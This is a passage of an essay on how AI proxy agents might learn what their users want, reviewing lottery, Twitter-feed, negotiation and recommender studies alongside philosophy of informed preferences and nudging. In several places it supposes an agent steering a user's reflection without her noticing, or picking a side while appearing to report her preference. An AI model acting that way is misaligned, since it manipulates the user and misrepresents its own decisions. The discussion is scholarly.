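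Real stakes seem to reduce the conflict between people's choices and the prices they set, but only partly. In the first experiment, students who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the other one in 83% of cases. The figure was still 56% in a later experiment, in which 14 students played for real money, received long and careful instructions, and could revise their answers. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the money.

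This research gives no reason to prefer the record to the user's words. Choosing also answers a question, and Slovic cautions against assuming that the choice is the true preference and the price is the error. In experiments from the early 1990s, a market eliminated the reversals when people made similar decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent. That suggests trusting both words and choices more where the user has had plenty of practice. Someone who has rented six flats probably knows what she wants from the seventh. Dana has never reconciled with a brother before, so both what she says about it and what she does may depend heavily on how the matter comes up.

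### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang tested whether people's own words or their past choices better helped an AI agent predict what they would choose next. They ran the experiment online in early 2026 with American adults and kept 267 after excluding those whose prompts were uninformative or contained pasted text.

Each participant first made thirteen choices, each between two lotteries. Some were easy because one lottery was plainly better, and others were hard. Participants then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could see their thirteen choices as they wrote. Finally, they made thirteen new choices between similar lotteries. To keep participants from trying to match their earlier prompt, Ellis and Huang did not tell them that these new choices would be used to grade the AI. Participants had good reason to take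 each step seriously because their bonus could depend on one of their own choices or on one that an agent made for them.

Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different kinds of information.

| What Claude knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
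| All thirteen choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts was small but statistically significant, and it held for both easy and hard pairs. Two hard choices improved Claude's predictions as much as a whole prompt. Claude could predict 65% of the choices without knowing anything about the person. Prompts raised that by 6 percentage points, and choices raised it by 9.

The AI-written prompts suggest that words could have conveyed about as much as the choices did, if people had found the right ones. Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as the participants' own and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times more often, while the participants more often wrote "highest" and "chance". But Claude wrote its prompts from the thirteen choices, so they restated the record and added nothing that only the person could have supplied.

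Results varied widely around these averages. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with ties for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage for people whose decisions departed from the standard economic theory of risk. Such a person might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so the theory implies that the person's preference should stay the same. Both kinds of agent did worse with people who showed more patterns like this, but accuracy fell faster for the agents that relied on prompts. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people weigh several things at once, which they can do without being able to describe how.

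Participants also decided whether the agent with their choices or the agent with their prompt should act for them. When one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people chose the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. A user who tells her agent to trust her instructions over her habits, or the reverse, may therefore be wrong about which represents her better.

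In a further test, agents received both kinds of information in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference fits with how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this. If the difference extends beyond lotteries, whether Dana's agent follows her remark or her silence may depend partly on which company's model it runs on.

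These results don't show that choices are the right guide, because the experiment counts a person's later choices as the truth. By that standard, an agent that predicted every handful of chips a person took would score perfectly, even if she regretted them all. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear where she is prone to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. The experiment also didn't test the cases where words are most useful, which are new situations and withdrawn wishes. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and nobody had changed their mind about anything important in between.

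### What Twitter users said they wanted

An audit of Twitter used the opposite standard, judging the platform's choice of posts by what users said about them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected data from 806 American users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage with them.

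For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown. Milli and colleagues also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They used this second set as a baseline because it reflected the user's own choice of accounts. They mixed the two sets, and the users answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

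The tweets that the algorithm picked were more partisan than the baseline and more hostile towards the political side that the reader opposed, both by a modest 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection.

Users rated the political tweets that the algorithm selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the baseline, though across all tweets they rated its selection slightly higher. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but for political tweets that extra time was a poor sign of what people said they wanted to see.

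Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty for each user, by what the user had said about them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side. They were also less hostile towards the user's own side but about as hostile towards the other. A feed based on what people say they want to see may therefore reinforce what they already believe.

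In politics, people seem to favour their own side even when they stop to think, which complicates the idea that prejudice comes mainly from fast, thoughtless behaviour. Agan and colleagues found more bias in the Facebook algorithm that learned from quick reactions, but they studied race and religion. If a user told her agent to hide messages from a cousin whose politics she dislikes, she would be expressing a considered preference, even if it left her with less contact with her family.

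The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the narrowing. The audit also took one snapshot of each user's feed, so it could not show whether the effects last.

The lottery experiment seems to favour behaviour and the Twitter audit seems to favour words, but they do not contradict each other. Ellis and Huang asked which information better predicts a person's next choice, while Milli and colleagues asked whether people want what holds their attention. If Milli and colleagues had graded each feed by how long it kept people on the site, the algorithm's feed would probably have scored higher. The behaviour also differed. People choosing between two lotteries for money have time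 to think and little to tempt them, whereas an angry tweet can hold their attention before they have decided whether they want to read it.

The two studies also asked for different kinds of statements. Participants in the lottery experiment had to write a general rule for choices they had not yet seen, while the Twitter users only had to react to a tweet in front of them, which is easier. So Dana's answer to "Would you like to go to this dinner?" would probably guide her agent better than a general statement about her family, because it would concern the actual decision. This doesn't settle whether the agent should interrupt her to ask.

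### Some people write better instructions than others

Two people who want the same thing may differ greatly in how well they describe it. To study the consequences, the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had participants in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) instruct AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Participants wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

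Everyone earned a larger bonus if their agents got more of the $4,000, so differences in what people wanted could not explain differences in the results. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the text of their prompts explained 63%. Participants' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about either, and sometimes the pattern was the reverse of that among human bargainers.

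Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an employment contract, which cannot cover everything that might happen. They call the ability to write a good prompt "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality. Consistent with this, Ellis and Huang found that prompts did nearly as well as choices for participants who were comfortable with AI. The record may offer some protection to people who write poor instructions, because they do not have to put it into words.

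In Anthropic's trading experiment, however, telling an agent how to negotiate had little clear effect. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions did not significantly raise the chance of a sale or lower the price that buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, a seller with Anthropic's stronger model received $2.68 more on average than one with its weaker model, in a market where the median price was $12.

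*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that Imas and colleagues held the model fixed and varied who wrote the prompts, whereas Anthropic varied the model. The instructions in the two experiments also differed, since the car buyers and sellers wrote whole strategies and Anthropic's employees mostly described the manner they wanted. The asking prices suggest that a definite number helps an agent more than a request to be tough. By the same reasoning, "I'll see him, but only if Mum is there" would help Dana's agent more than "be nice to my brother".

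### When people help to design their own agent

If people write poor instructions, an agent's makers could help by drafting a description of the user and letting her correct it until it seems right. Fell tried this with 12 people in Britain, using agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. GPT-5 drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the draft, answered three test questions, and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the system revised the description and the agent tried again.

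The participants enjoyed the process, and 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents new questions separately, the answers matched well for some people and poorly for others. The agents resembled one another more than the people did. They gave strong answers more often than the participants and never chose the neutral answer, which the participants sometimes did. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on slowing down electric car charging when little renewable power was available, the agent was for the idea and the user was against it. The agents wrote about the needs of the electricity grid, while the people worried that they might need the car.

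Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons it might build more trust than the agents deserved. If the agent's answer in the interview wasn't fairly close to the participant's own, a revision and another try followed, so most participants had seen the agent succeed by the end. They never saw how it did on the new questions. People also tend to accept vague, pleasant descriptions as personal, and to value things they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. One had argued that a cheap energy tariff with restricted hours would discourage people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it could be for some households to shift their energy use, and the participant decided that it had captured "everything that I would want".

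That participant may have learned something, or may have preferred to sound kinder. Fell doesn't claim that the separate answers reveal what people really wanted, because few participants had settled views on energy tariffs. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group who received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show that helping with the design caused the trust. It does show that people can be confident in an agent that often answers differently from them, and that their approval of a description of themselves is a weak test of whether the agent will act as they want.

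Dana's agent might draft the sentence "Family matters deeply to you" and ask her to confirm it. She would probably say yes, since it is flattering and close to what she said. But the sentence is too general to help the agent answer her brother's invitation, and confirming it would make her more likely to trust whatever the agent sent.

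## Can an agent know what its user would want on reflection?

Dana could agree that family matters deeply to her without thinking about her brother at all. To act on her reflective preference, her agent has to predict what she would want after reflection she hasn't yet done. Philosophers disagree about what exactly the agent would be predicting, and whether there is always an answer.

### Why informed wishes might count for more

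People often want things because they are mistaken about them. The philosopher David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Anyone who thinks welfare depends on a person's own wishes has to explain why granting this one would not benefit her. A common answer is to count only the wishes she would have if she were better informed.

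The economist John Harsanyi held that the preferences that matter are those a person would have if she "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the best state of mind for rational choice (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt added a procedure in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. For example, a fear of flying might fade, while a love of the sea probably wouldn't.

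In 1986, Peter Railton pointed out that a fully informed person wants what suits someone with full information. She would never want to ask for directions, for example, although the real person might badly need to. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want for her actual, uninformed self, much as a good adviser considers what the client can manage.

Harry Frankfurt (1971) started from conflict within a person rather than a person's ignorance. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that want. Frankfurt called the second want a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, and thought it helps to show which impulses a person identifies with. His subject was free will, but writers on recommender systems have taken up the idea. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes Schuster and Lazar's example of a reader who keeps clicking on headlines about nineties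 celebrities but would rather not be that sort of reader. A reader who is happy with the habit clicks on the same headlines. *Recommended Selves* concludes that a system can't infer second-order preferences from behaviour and could hardly avoid asking about them.

Dana's agent could act differently depending on which of these accounts it followed. Suppose she misses her brother but doesn't know that he has stopped drinking and regrets their quarrel. If she knew this, she would want to go to dinner, so an agent following Harsanyi or Brandt would accept. Railton's adviser would also consider what the real Dana doesn't know. A fully informed Dana could avoid the two subjects that make her brother lose his temper, but the real Dana would bring them up by accident, so the adviser might want her to suggest a short walk instead. Now suppose Dana wishes she didn't miss him, because he once took money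 from their mother and going back to him feels disloyal. An agent that followed this second-order desire would decline the dinner.

The accounts can be combined, since a second-order desire may also rest on a mistake. For example, her mother may have given him the money and never mentioned it. But telling an agent to do "what the user would want on reflection" gives it no instruction until somebody decides which kind of reflection that means.

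### Could one adviser take in every life?

To advise Dana properly, her informed self would need to know what life is like both with her brother and without him. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Against utilitarianism*.

If the adviser only reads descriptions of the two lives, she misses whatever a person can learn only by living them, so she has to live both. If she kept her memories from one life to the next, she would enter the lonely life remembering the happy one, or the other way round, and the second would not feel to her as it would to Dana. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would experience both as Dana would, but she might judge them differently at different times, and she would have no way to tell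 which judgement to trust.

Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the adviser's authority. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had lived ten thousand lives might find a family quarrel trivial, but Dana could reasonably answer that it isn't trivial to her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu writes that Rosati also thought such theories cannot help a person decide what kind of person to be, because they identify the person with her current motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. If Dana wants to become more forgiving, her adviser can take that into account.

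Other replies lower the standard the adviser must meet. Gwern cites Stephen Campbell, who thinks a rough ranking of lives would be enough, since people already manage with rough rankings, even of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern argues that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who must never err, and that most of it fails without that assumption.

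But if the informed Dana's verdict is what makes something good for Dana, it is hard to see how she could be wrong. If she can be wrong, her verdict is only evidence of what is good for Dana, and something else must make it good. David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* also quotes, used a watch to make a related point. It makes sense to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be right, and a fresh battery would not improve it. Similarly, if Dana's wishes settle what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve her information before consulting them.

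A proxy agent can avoid part of this dispute because it doesn't need a definition of welfare. Most people would want someone acting for them to use a fact they had missed, even if they had no theory of why this benefits them. The agent still has to predict how Dana would respond to the fact.

### Experiences that change the judge

That forecast becomes harder if the choice may change her. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change their central preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first effect with durian, a fruit whose taste no description conveys. Eating durian doesn't change most people's values, but having a child, Paul's main example, may change both what a person knows and what she cares about. She can't assess parenthood beforehand because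 she doesn't know what it is like, and afterwards she would assess it by a parent's standards.

One dinner is unlikely to transform Dana, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that relationships can change people little by little. Five years after a reconciliation, Dana might put her family first and be grateful that she went, but if she had declined, she might prize her independence and be just as sure that she chose well. If both are possible, her agent can't settle the matter by predicting that she would be pleased with the outcome.

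Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening's babysitting. These replies fit Dana's case well, since she grew up with her brother and has a fair idea of what his company is like. Paul answers that someone with enough similar experience isn't facing a transformative choice. Even if Paul is right, Dana's agent could still work out what she would want on reflection for many of her choices.

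Another reply is that a choice can be rational even if the chooser doesn't know what the outcome would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone is glad to have looked into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. An agent could likewise know that most people who answer an estranged sibling are glad they did, without knowing what answering would be like for Dana. Paul objects that in a choice this personal, a person chooses authentically only if she decides for herself what value the outcome has.

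Sarah Moss identifies a further problem with such statistics. In her example, half the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply apply the first figure to herself. Dana's agent would have the same problem. The figure for all estranged siblings may be encouraging while the figure for people whose sibling took money from a parent is discouraging, and the agent may not know that any money was taken.

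Richard Pettigrew would give some weight to the preferences that each of a person's future selves will probably have. How much weight each self deserves is a separate problem.

### Correcting only clear mistakes

Fumagalli defends a theory that counts the preferences people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, without requiring them to know everything, have unlimited powers of thought or be fully consistent. How much they need to know may depend on the person and the choice. For example, people need more information to choose a surgeon than to choose a sandwich.

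Bernheim has a stricter test for setting a choice aside, which Fumagalli also discusses. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen another available option without that misunderstanding. Suppose Dana sees her brother's name, assumes he wants a loan and swipes the message away. The message was a dinner invitation, which she would have accepted if she had read it. Swiping it away was a mistake by Bernheim's test. Turning the invitation down after reading it correctly would not be, even if her agent is confident that she would have enjoyed the dinner.

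This test doesn't require anyone to live ten thousand lives. It also suggests a modest remedy, which is for the agent to show Dana the line about dinner and leave the reply to her. But the test doesn't help when Dana fully understands the invitation and is torn about it.

### The rational person inside

When a person's choices conflict, economists treat some of them as mistakes, work out what she would have chosen without the mistakes, and count the result as her true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that it works in some cases. For example, when energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less.

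Most cases have no such objective ranking. In a 1990 experiment, researchers offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Being told you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

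Infante and colleagues also describe workers who chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, whatever the time of delivery. An economist who says these workers truly preferred a healthier snack, such as an apple, is adding their own judgment about which snack is better.

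Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. This person always knows what she wants, even when hunger, habit or wording distorts what she does. Economists who rely on this idea never explain how she reasons, and there is little reason to believe she exists. If she doesn't, removing the distortions may leave no preference behind. An agent would be making the same assumption if it attributed Dana's silence to anxiety and said that the "real" Dana wants to see her brother.

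Defenders of purification say they don't need this inner person. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the charges that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and that economists have little evidence for them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An outsider can check whether someone's preferences fit together without supposing that there is a better reasoner inside her. Fumagalli adds that a range of values is often enough for an economist. If a user values a mug at between $3 and $7, her agent can safely buy one for $2 and refuse one at $9, but it can't tell from the range whether to buy one at $5.

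Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that purified preferences are best understood as those a person ought to have, given their own desires. But she argues that those desires may not determine these preferences. For example, someone choosing between three flats might care about space, a short commute and being near nature.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
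| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three homes, C, D and E. She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger still and closer to nature. But she also prefers C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow this cycle, so it requires her to change one of the three preferences, but changing any of them would do. If she has never decided how much an extra room matters against a longer commute, there is no correct answer for an economist to find.

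This objection matters more for a proxy agent than the doubts about an inner person do. Dana may never have settled whether loyalty to her mother matters more to her than missing her brother. If so, ten more years of messages wouldn't reveal her reflective preference, because she hasn't formed one. An agent that picked a side would be making the decision for her while appearing to report her preference.

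### What people say they would ideally read

Philosophers and economists can leave open whether a reflective preference exists in a given case, but engineers who want a system to act on one have to measure something. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) measured ideal preferences, meaning what people say they would ideally want.

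Khambatta and colleagues trained two sets of models on ratings from 898 people, who looked at 52 posts about news articles. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later, how much they "actually" wanted to read it, and how much they would "ideally" want to. Both sets of models used a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 articles to make predictions about the other ten. One set predicted which article the person would actually most want to read, and the other predicted which they would ideally want to read.

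In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. They were randomly assigned to receive an article that matched their predicted actual preference, one that matched their predicted ideal preference, or one picked at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people whose two tailored recommendations would have been different articles. Except for the first and last rows, the figures are average scores on a seven-point scale.

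| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

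People were less keen to read what they ideally wanted and enjoyed it less, but they had a higher opinion of it afterwards. The model based on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal, which a platform that counted only clicks would also have chosen.

Each person in the experiment read only one article, and had to read it even if they had declined it. The benefits were all self-reported in the same session, so nobody knows whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances. The word "ideally" also encourages flattering answers, and people who have just read something worthy may feel they should call it time well spent. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so the effect may be smaller for an ordinary day's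 news.

The participants also weren't asked to think their answers through, so an ideal preference is only indirect evidence of what someone would want on reflection. Still, the method shows that a system need not ask every user about her ideals. The main participants never stated theirs. The models learned how ideals relate to other ratings from 898 people who had answered the question directly, then used that relationship to predict the main participants' ideals. This qualifies the argument in *Recommended Selves*, although the inputs were stated intentions to read or save, not clicks.

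People also gave up fairly little with the ideal recommendations. Among those in the first study for whom the two models disagreed, the ideal model's choice scored about 15 points higher out of 100 for what they ideally wanted and only 4 points lower for what they actually wanted. Dana's options differ more than two news articles do, and she can't judge whether time with her brother is worthwhile by trying it for two minutes, as she could with an article.

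Later research bears on parts of this result but does not repeat the experiment. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues showed that what holds people's attention in a real feed can differ from what they say they want. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) used data from the film site MovieLens, where members guessed how they would rate a film. A single guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's machine signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the specific film, which is another reason to ask Dana about this dinner and not about family in general. But members did not answer most of the site's requests for a guess. The guesses were also about enjoyment, and people can correctly predict that they will love a film they would ideally skip.

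### Getting the user to reflect

An agent could also help its user reflect and then use her conclusions. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for this. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a software character gather apples on a small grid, which also had garbage to pick up and three other characters with their own orchards.

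The system first grouped the possible scenes and showed participants a typical scene from each group, so that they saw a variety. They judged whether the character had behaved respectfully and explained why. The system then used a language model to guess which features they were relying on and to prompt them to consider whether others they might have missed mattered. Someone who had thought only about trespassing might now consider whether the character should clear up garbage before taking apples. Participants could revise their answers afterward, and 7 of the 21 did.

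Next, the system looked for the scene it was least sure about. If p is the probability that the model assigned to "respectful" and q the probability it assigned to "disrespectful", its uncertainty was

U = 1 − |p − q|

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, U is 0.2. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, U is 0.9, so the system would ask about that scene. Finally, the model judged new scenes based on the whole conversation. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

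Blair and colleagues compared this system with one that picked its examples in the same way but left out the reflective discussion. The reflective version matched participants' own judgements of new scenes 68% of the time, against 59% for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine people considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. The reflective version scored 65% and the other 53%, but this result is much less certain because so few people took part.

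Reflective dialogue didn't always beat simply training a model on examples. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgements scored 59% in the first study but 79% in the second. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree about what a term means and there are few examples to learn from, as with "closer to my family".

The system ran on GPT-3.5, which was long out of date by 2026, so newer models might score higher. But newer models aren't necessarily good at helping people reflect. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested frontier models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who discover what matters to them only as they shop. These customers were easier to help than real people, because a single well-chosen action by the assistant was enough to form a preference, and they never forgot or changed one. The models still failed to help them develop their preferences.

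One danger is that the agent steers the reflection without the user noticing. ReflectiMate, a reflection assistant, normally decides when to move a conversation to another side of a decision. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) presents a version that instead described the pattern it had observed, asked whether the user recognised it, and let her choose where to go next. If she disagreed, she described the pattern she saw. Dana's agent might point out that she has talked only about what could go wrong at dinner. She could then turn to what might go well, or explain that the risks are what matter to her.

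### When approval proves little

The natural way to check a prediction about someone's reflective preference is to ask her later whether she approves, but she might have approved of the opposite choice too. Suppose Dana's agent accepts the invitation, and she thanks it a week later. If it had declined and told her that her brother would probably have asked for money, she might have thanked it for that as well.

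Her approval is informative only if she is more likely to give it when the agent was right than when it was wrong. Suppose that before the dinner there was a 60% chance that the agent had predicted her reflective preference correctly. If she would approve 90% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, her approval raises that chance to 82%. If she would approve 90% of the time in both cases, the chance stays at 60%. An agent that is good at justifying its decisions gets more approval when it is wrong, which makes her approval weaker evidence that it was right.

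The dialogue study has this weakness because participants judged the test scenes after talking to the system. In interviews, several said its suggestions had led them to rethink what respect meant. The system's higher accuracy could mean that it helped participants discover what they already valued, or that it gave them a definition and then predicted judgments based on it.

A result from Khambatta and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Among people who had declined the recommended article and then had to read it, those given an ideal recommendation reported more interest in similar articles than those given an actual one. The ideal recommendation may have matched a taste they didn't know they had, or reading the article may have created that taste. An agent that accepts dinner invitations for Dana could likewise change her preferences so that she becomes glad it does.

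Collecting people's judgements before the dialogue would remove the system's influence, but also the reflection. It would be better for some of the reflection to happen without the agent. Dana's agent could record its prediction, then give her the invitation and the old messages with no draft or summary. She could think about them alone or talk to a friend who knows her brother. If her conclusion matched the prediction, that would be better evidence for the prediction than her thanks, because she would have reached it without the agent's draft or summary.

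## May an agent steer its user for the user's own good?

Leaving Dana alone with the invitation works only if she thinks about it. If she puts it off, as she may have done with her brother's earlier messages, the dinner will pass without a reply. Her agent could nudge her, for example by moving the invitation to the top of her morning digest or by drafting a friendly reply she can send with one tap. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of influence in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), which they define as steering people towards what they would judge better for themselves while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

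### The cafeteria argument

Thaler and Sunstein start with a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange the food to make them better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Their general argument has five premises.

1. People sometimes make choices that they would change if they had complete information, unlimited powers of thought and no lack of willpower.
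2. Somebody has to decide how to arrange the options, including the default, which is what happens to people who do nothing.
3. The arrangement affects what people choose.
4. It is better to pick an arrangement because it helps people than to pick one at random or to harm them.
5. Steering people in this way coerces nobody, as long as they can easily choose something else.

They conclude that whoever sets up a choice should arrange it in the way most likely to make people better off, and should keep it easy to opt out.

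Part of their evidence for the first premise comes from employees who brought their retirement statements to a laboratory. The researchers showed each employee the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: the employee's own, one that copied the average choice of their colleagues, and one that copied the median choice. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

Thaler and Sunstein argue that an employer can't escape the second premise by making every employee tick yes or no, because that is just another arrangement. It leads to more enrolment than waiting for people to sign up and less than enrolling them automatically, and many employees would rather not have to choose. An agent that asked its user about every message would likewise be imposing choices on her.

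The inference from "some arrangement is unavoidable" to "paternalism is unavoidable" is weaker. By Thaler and Sunstein's own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if someone selects it to make people better off by influencing their choices. A director who arranges the food to keep the queue moving influences her customers without being paternalistic. Still, if another order would be healthier and have no drawbacks, she needs a reason to ignore that. Dana's agent is in the same position when it ranks the morning's messages, because it has to put the invitation somewhere on the list.

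### Better off, judged when?

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. Their best-known formula came five years later in their book *Nudge*. There, as the economist Robert Sugden points out, they say their recommendations should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

People may judge a choice differently before, during and after it. In January Dana wants to be closer to her family. On the evening the invitation arrives she wants to be left in peace, but the morning after the dinner she might be glad she went. Thaler and Sunstein's 2003 article suggests that, before the choice, a planner can ask what most people would pick if they had to decide explicitly. Afterwards, the planner can favour the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

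Both tests can fail. Thaler and Sunstein admit that the majority's answer may depend on the starting point. They also think inertia may be the main reason defaults are so powerful, and inertia would stop people from opting out even if they disliked the default.

Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example of the difficulty from Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers that plan. In a parallel world her employer enrols her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, and she prefers that one. Because Mary approves of her plan in both worlds, her employer can't use her judgement to choose between them.

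Sugden thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" in *Nudge* has two meanings. It may refer to the judgement of people who admit to a self-control problem and want help with it, such as a smoker who is trying to quit. Helping them respects their judgement, but Sugden considers such cases relatively rare, according to beoutlines' *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), a blog's outline of the debate. The phrase may also refer to what people would want if they had perfect information and willpower. This is the "purified" preference that Infante and colleagues criticised, and the planner has to decide what it is. Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between the two meanings and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either.

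In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) replied that most cases are easier than Mary's. Often people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them act on it, as when a patient who wants to take her pills gets a reminder. Many others agree that they lack self-control. Where people would be content with whatever they got, Sunstein suggested investigating their welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually select when they choose actively.

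A reminder might or might not serve a judgement Dana has already made. It would if she had told her agent "I keep putting off answering him and I hate it". But she didn't say that in her remark about family, and her agent shouldn't assume that her silence comes from weak will.

### How much defaults and other nudges change

Defaults have large effects, at least on pensions. Thaler and Sunstein cite the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, who found in 2001 that initial enrolment in a company's retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% after the company began enrolling new employees automatically. This agrees with what Beshears and colleagues found at the four companies they studied.

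Other nudges have shown much smaller effects. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 randomised trials that covered 23 million people and included every trial by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The typical group had 484 people in an academic trial and 10,006 in a government trial, so academics could often detect only large effects, and their null results tended to go unpublished.

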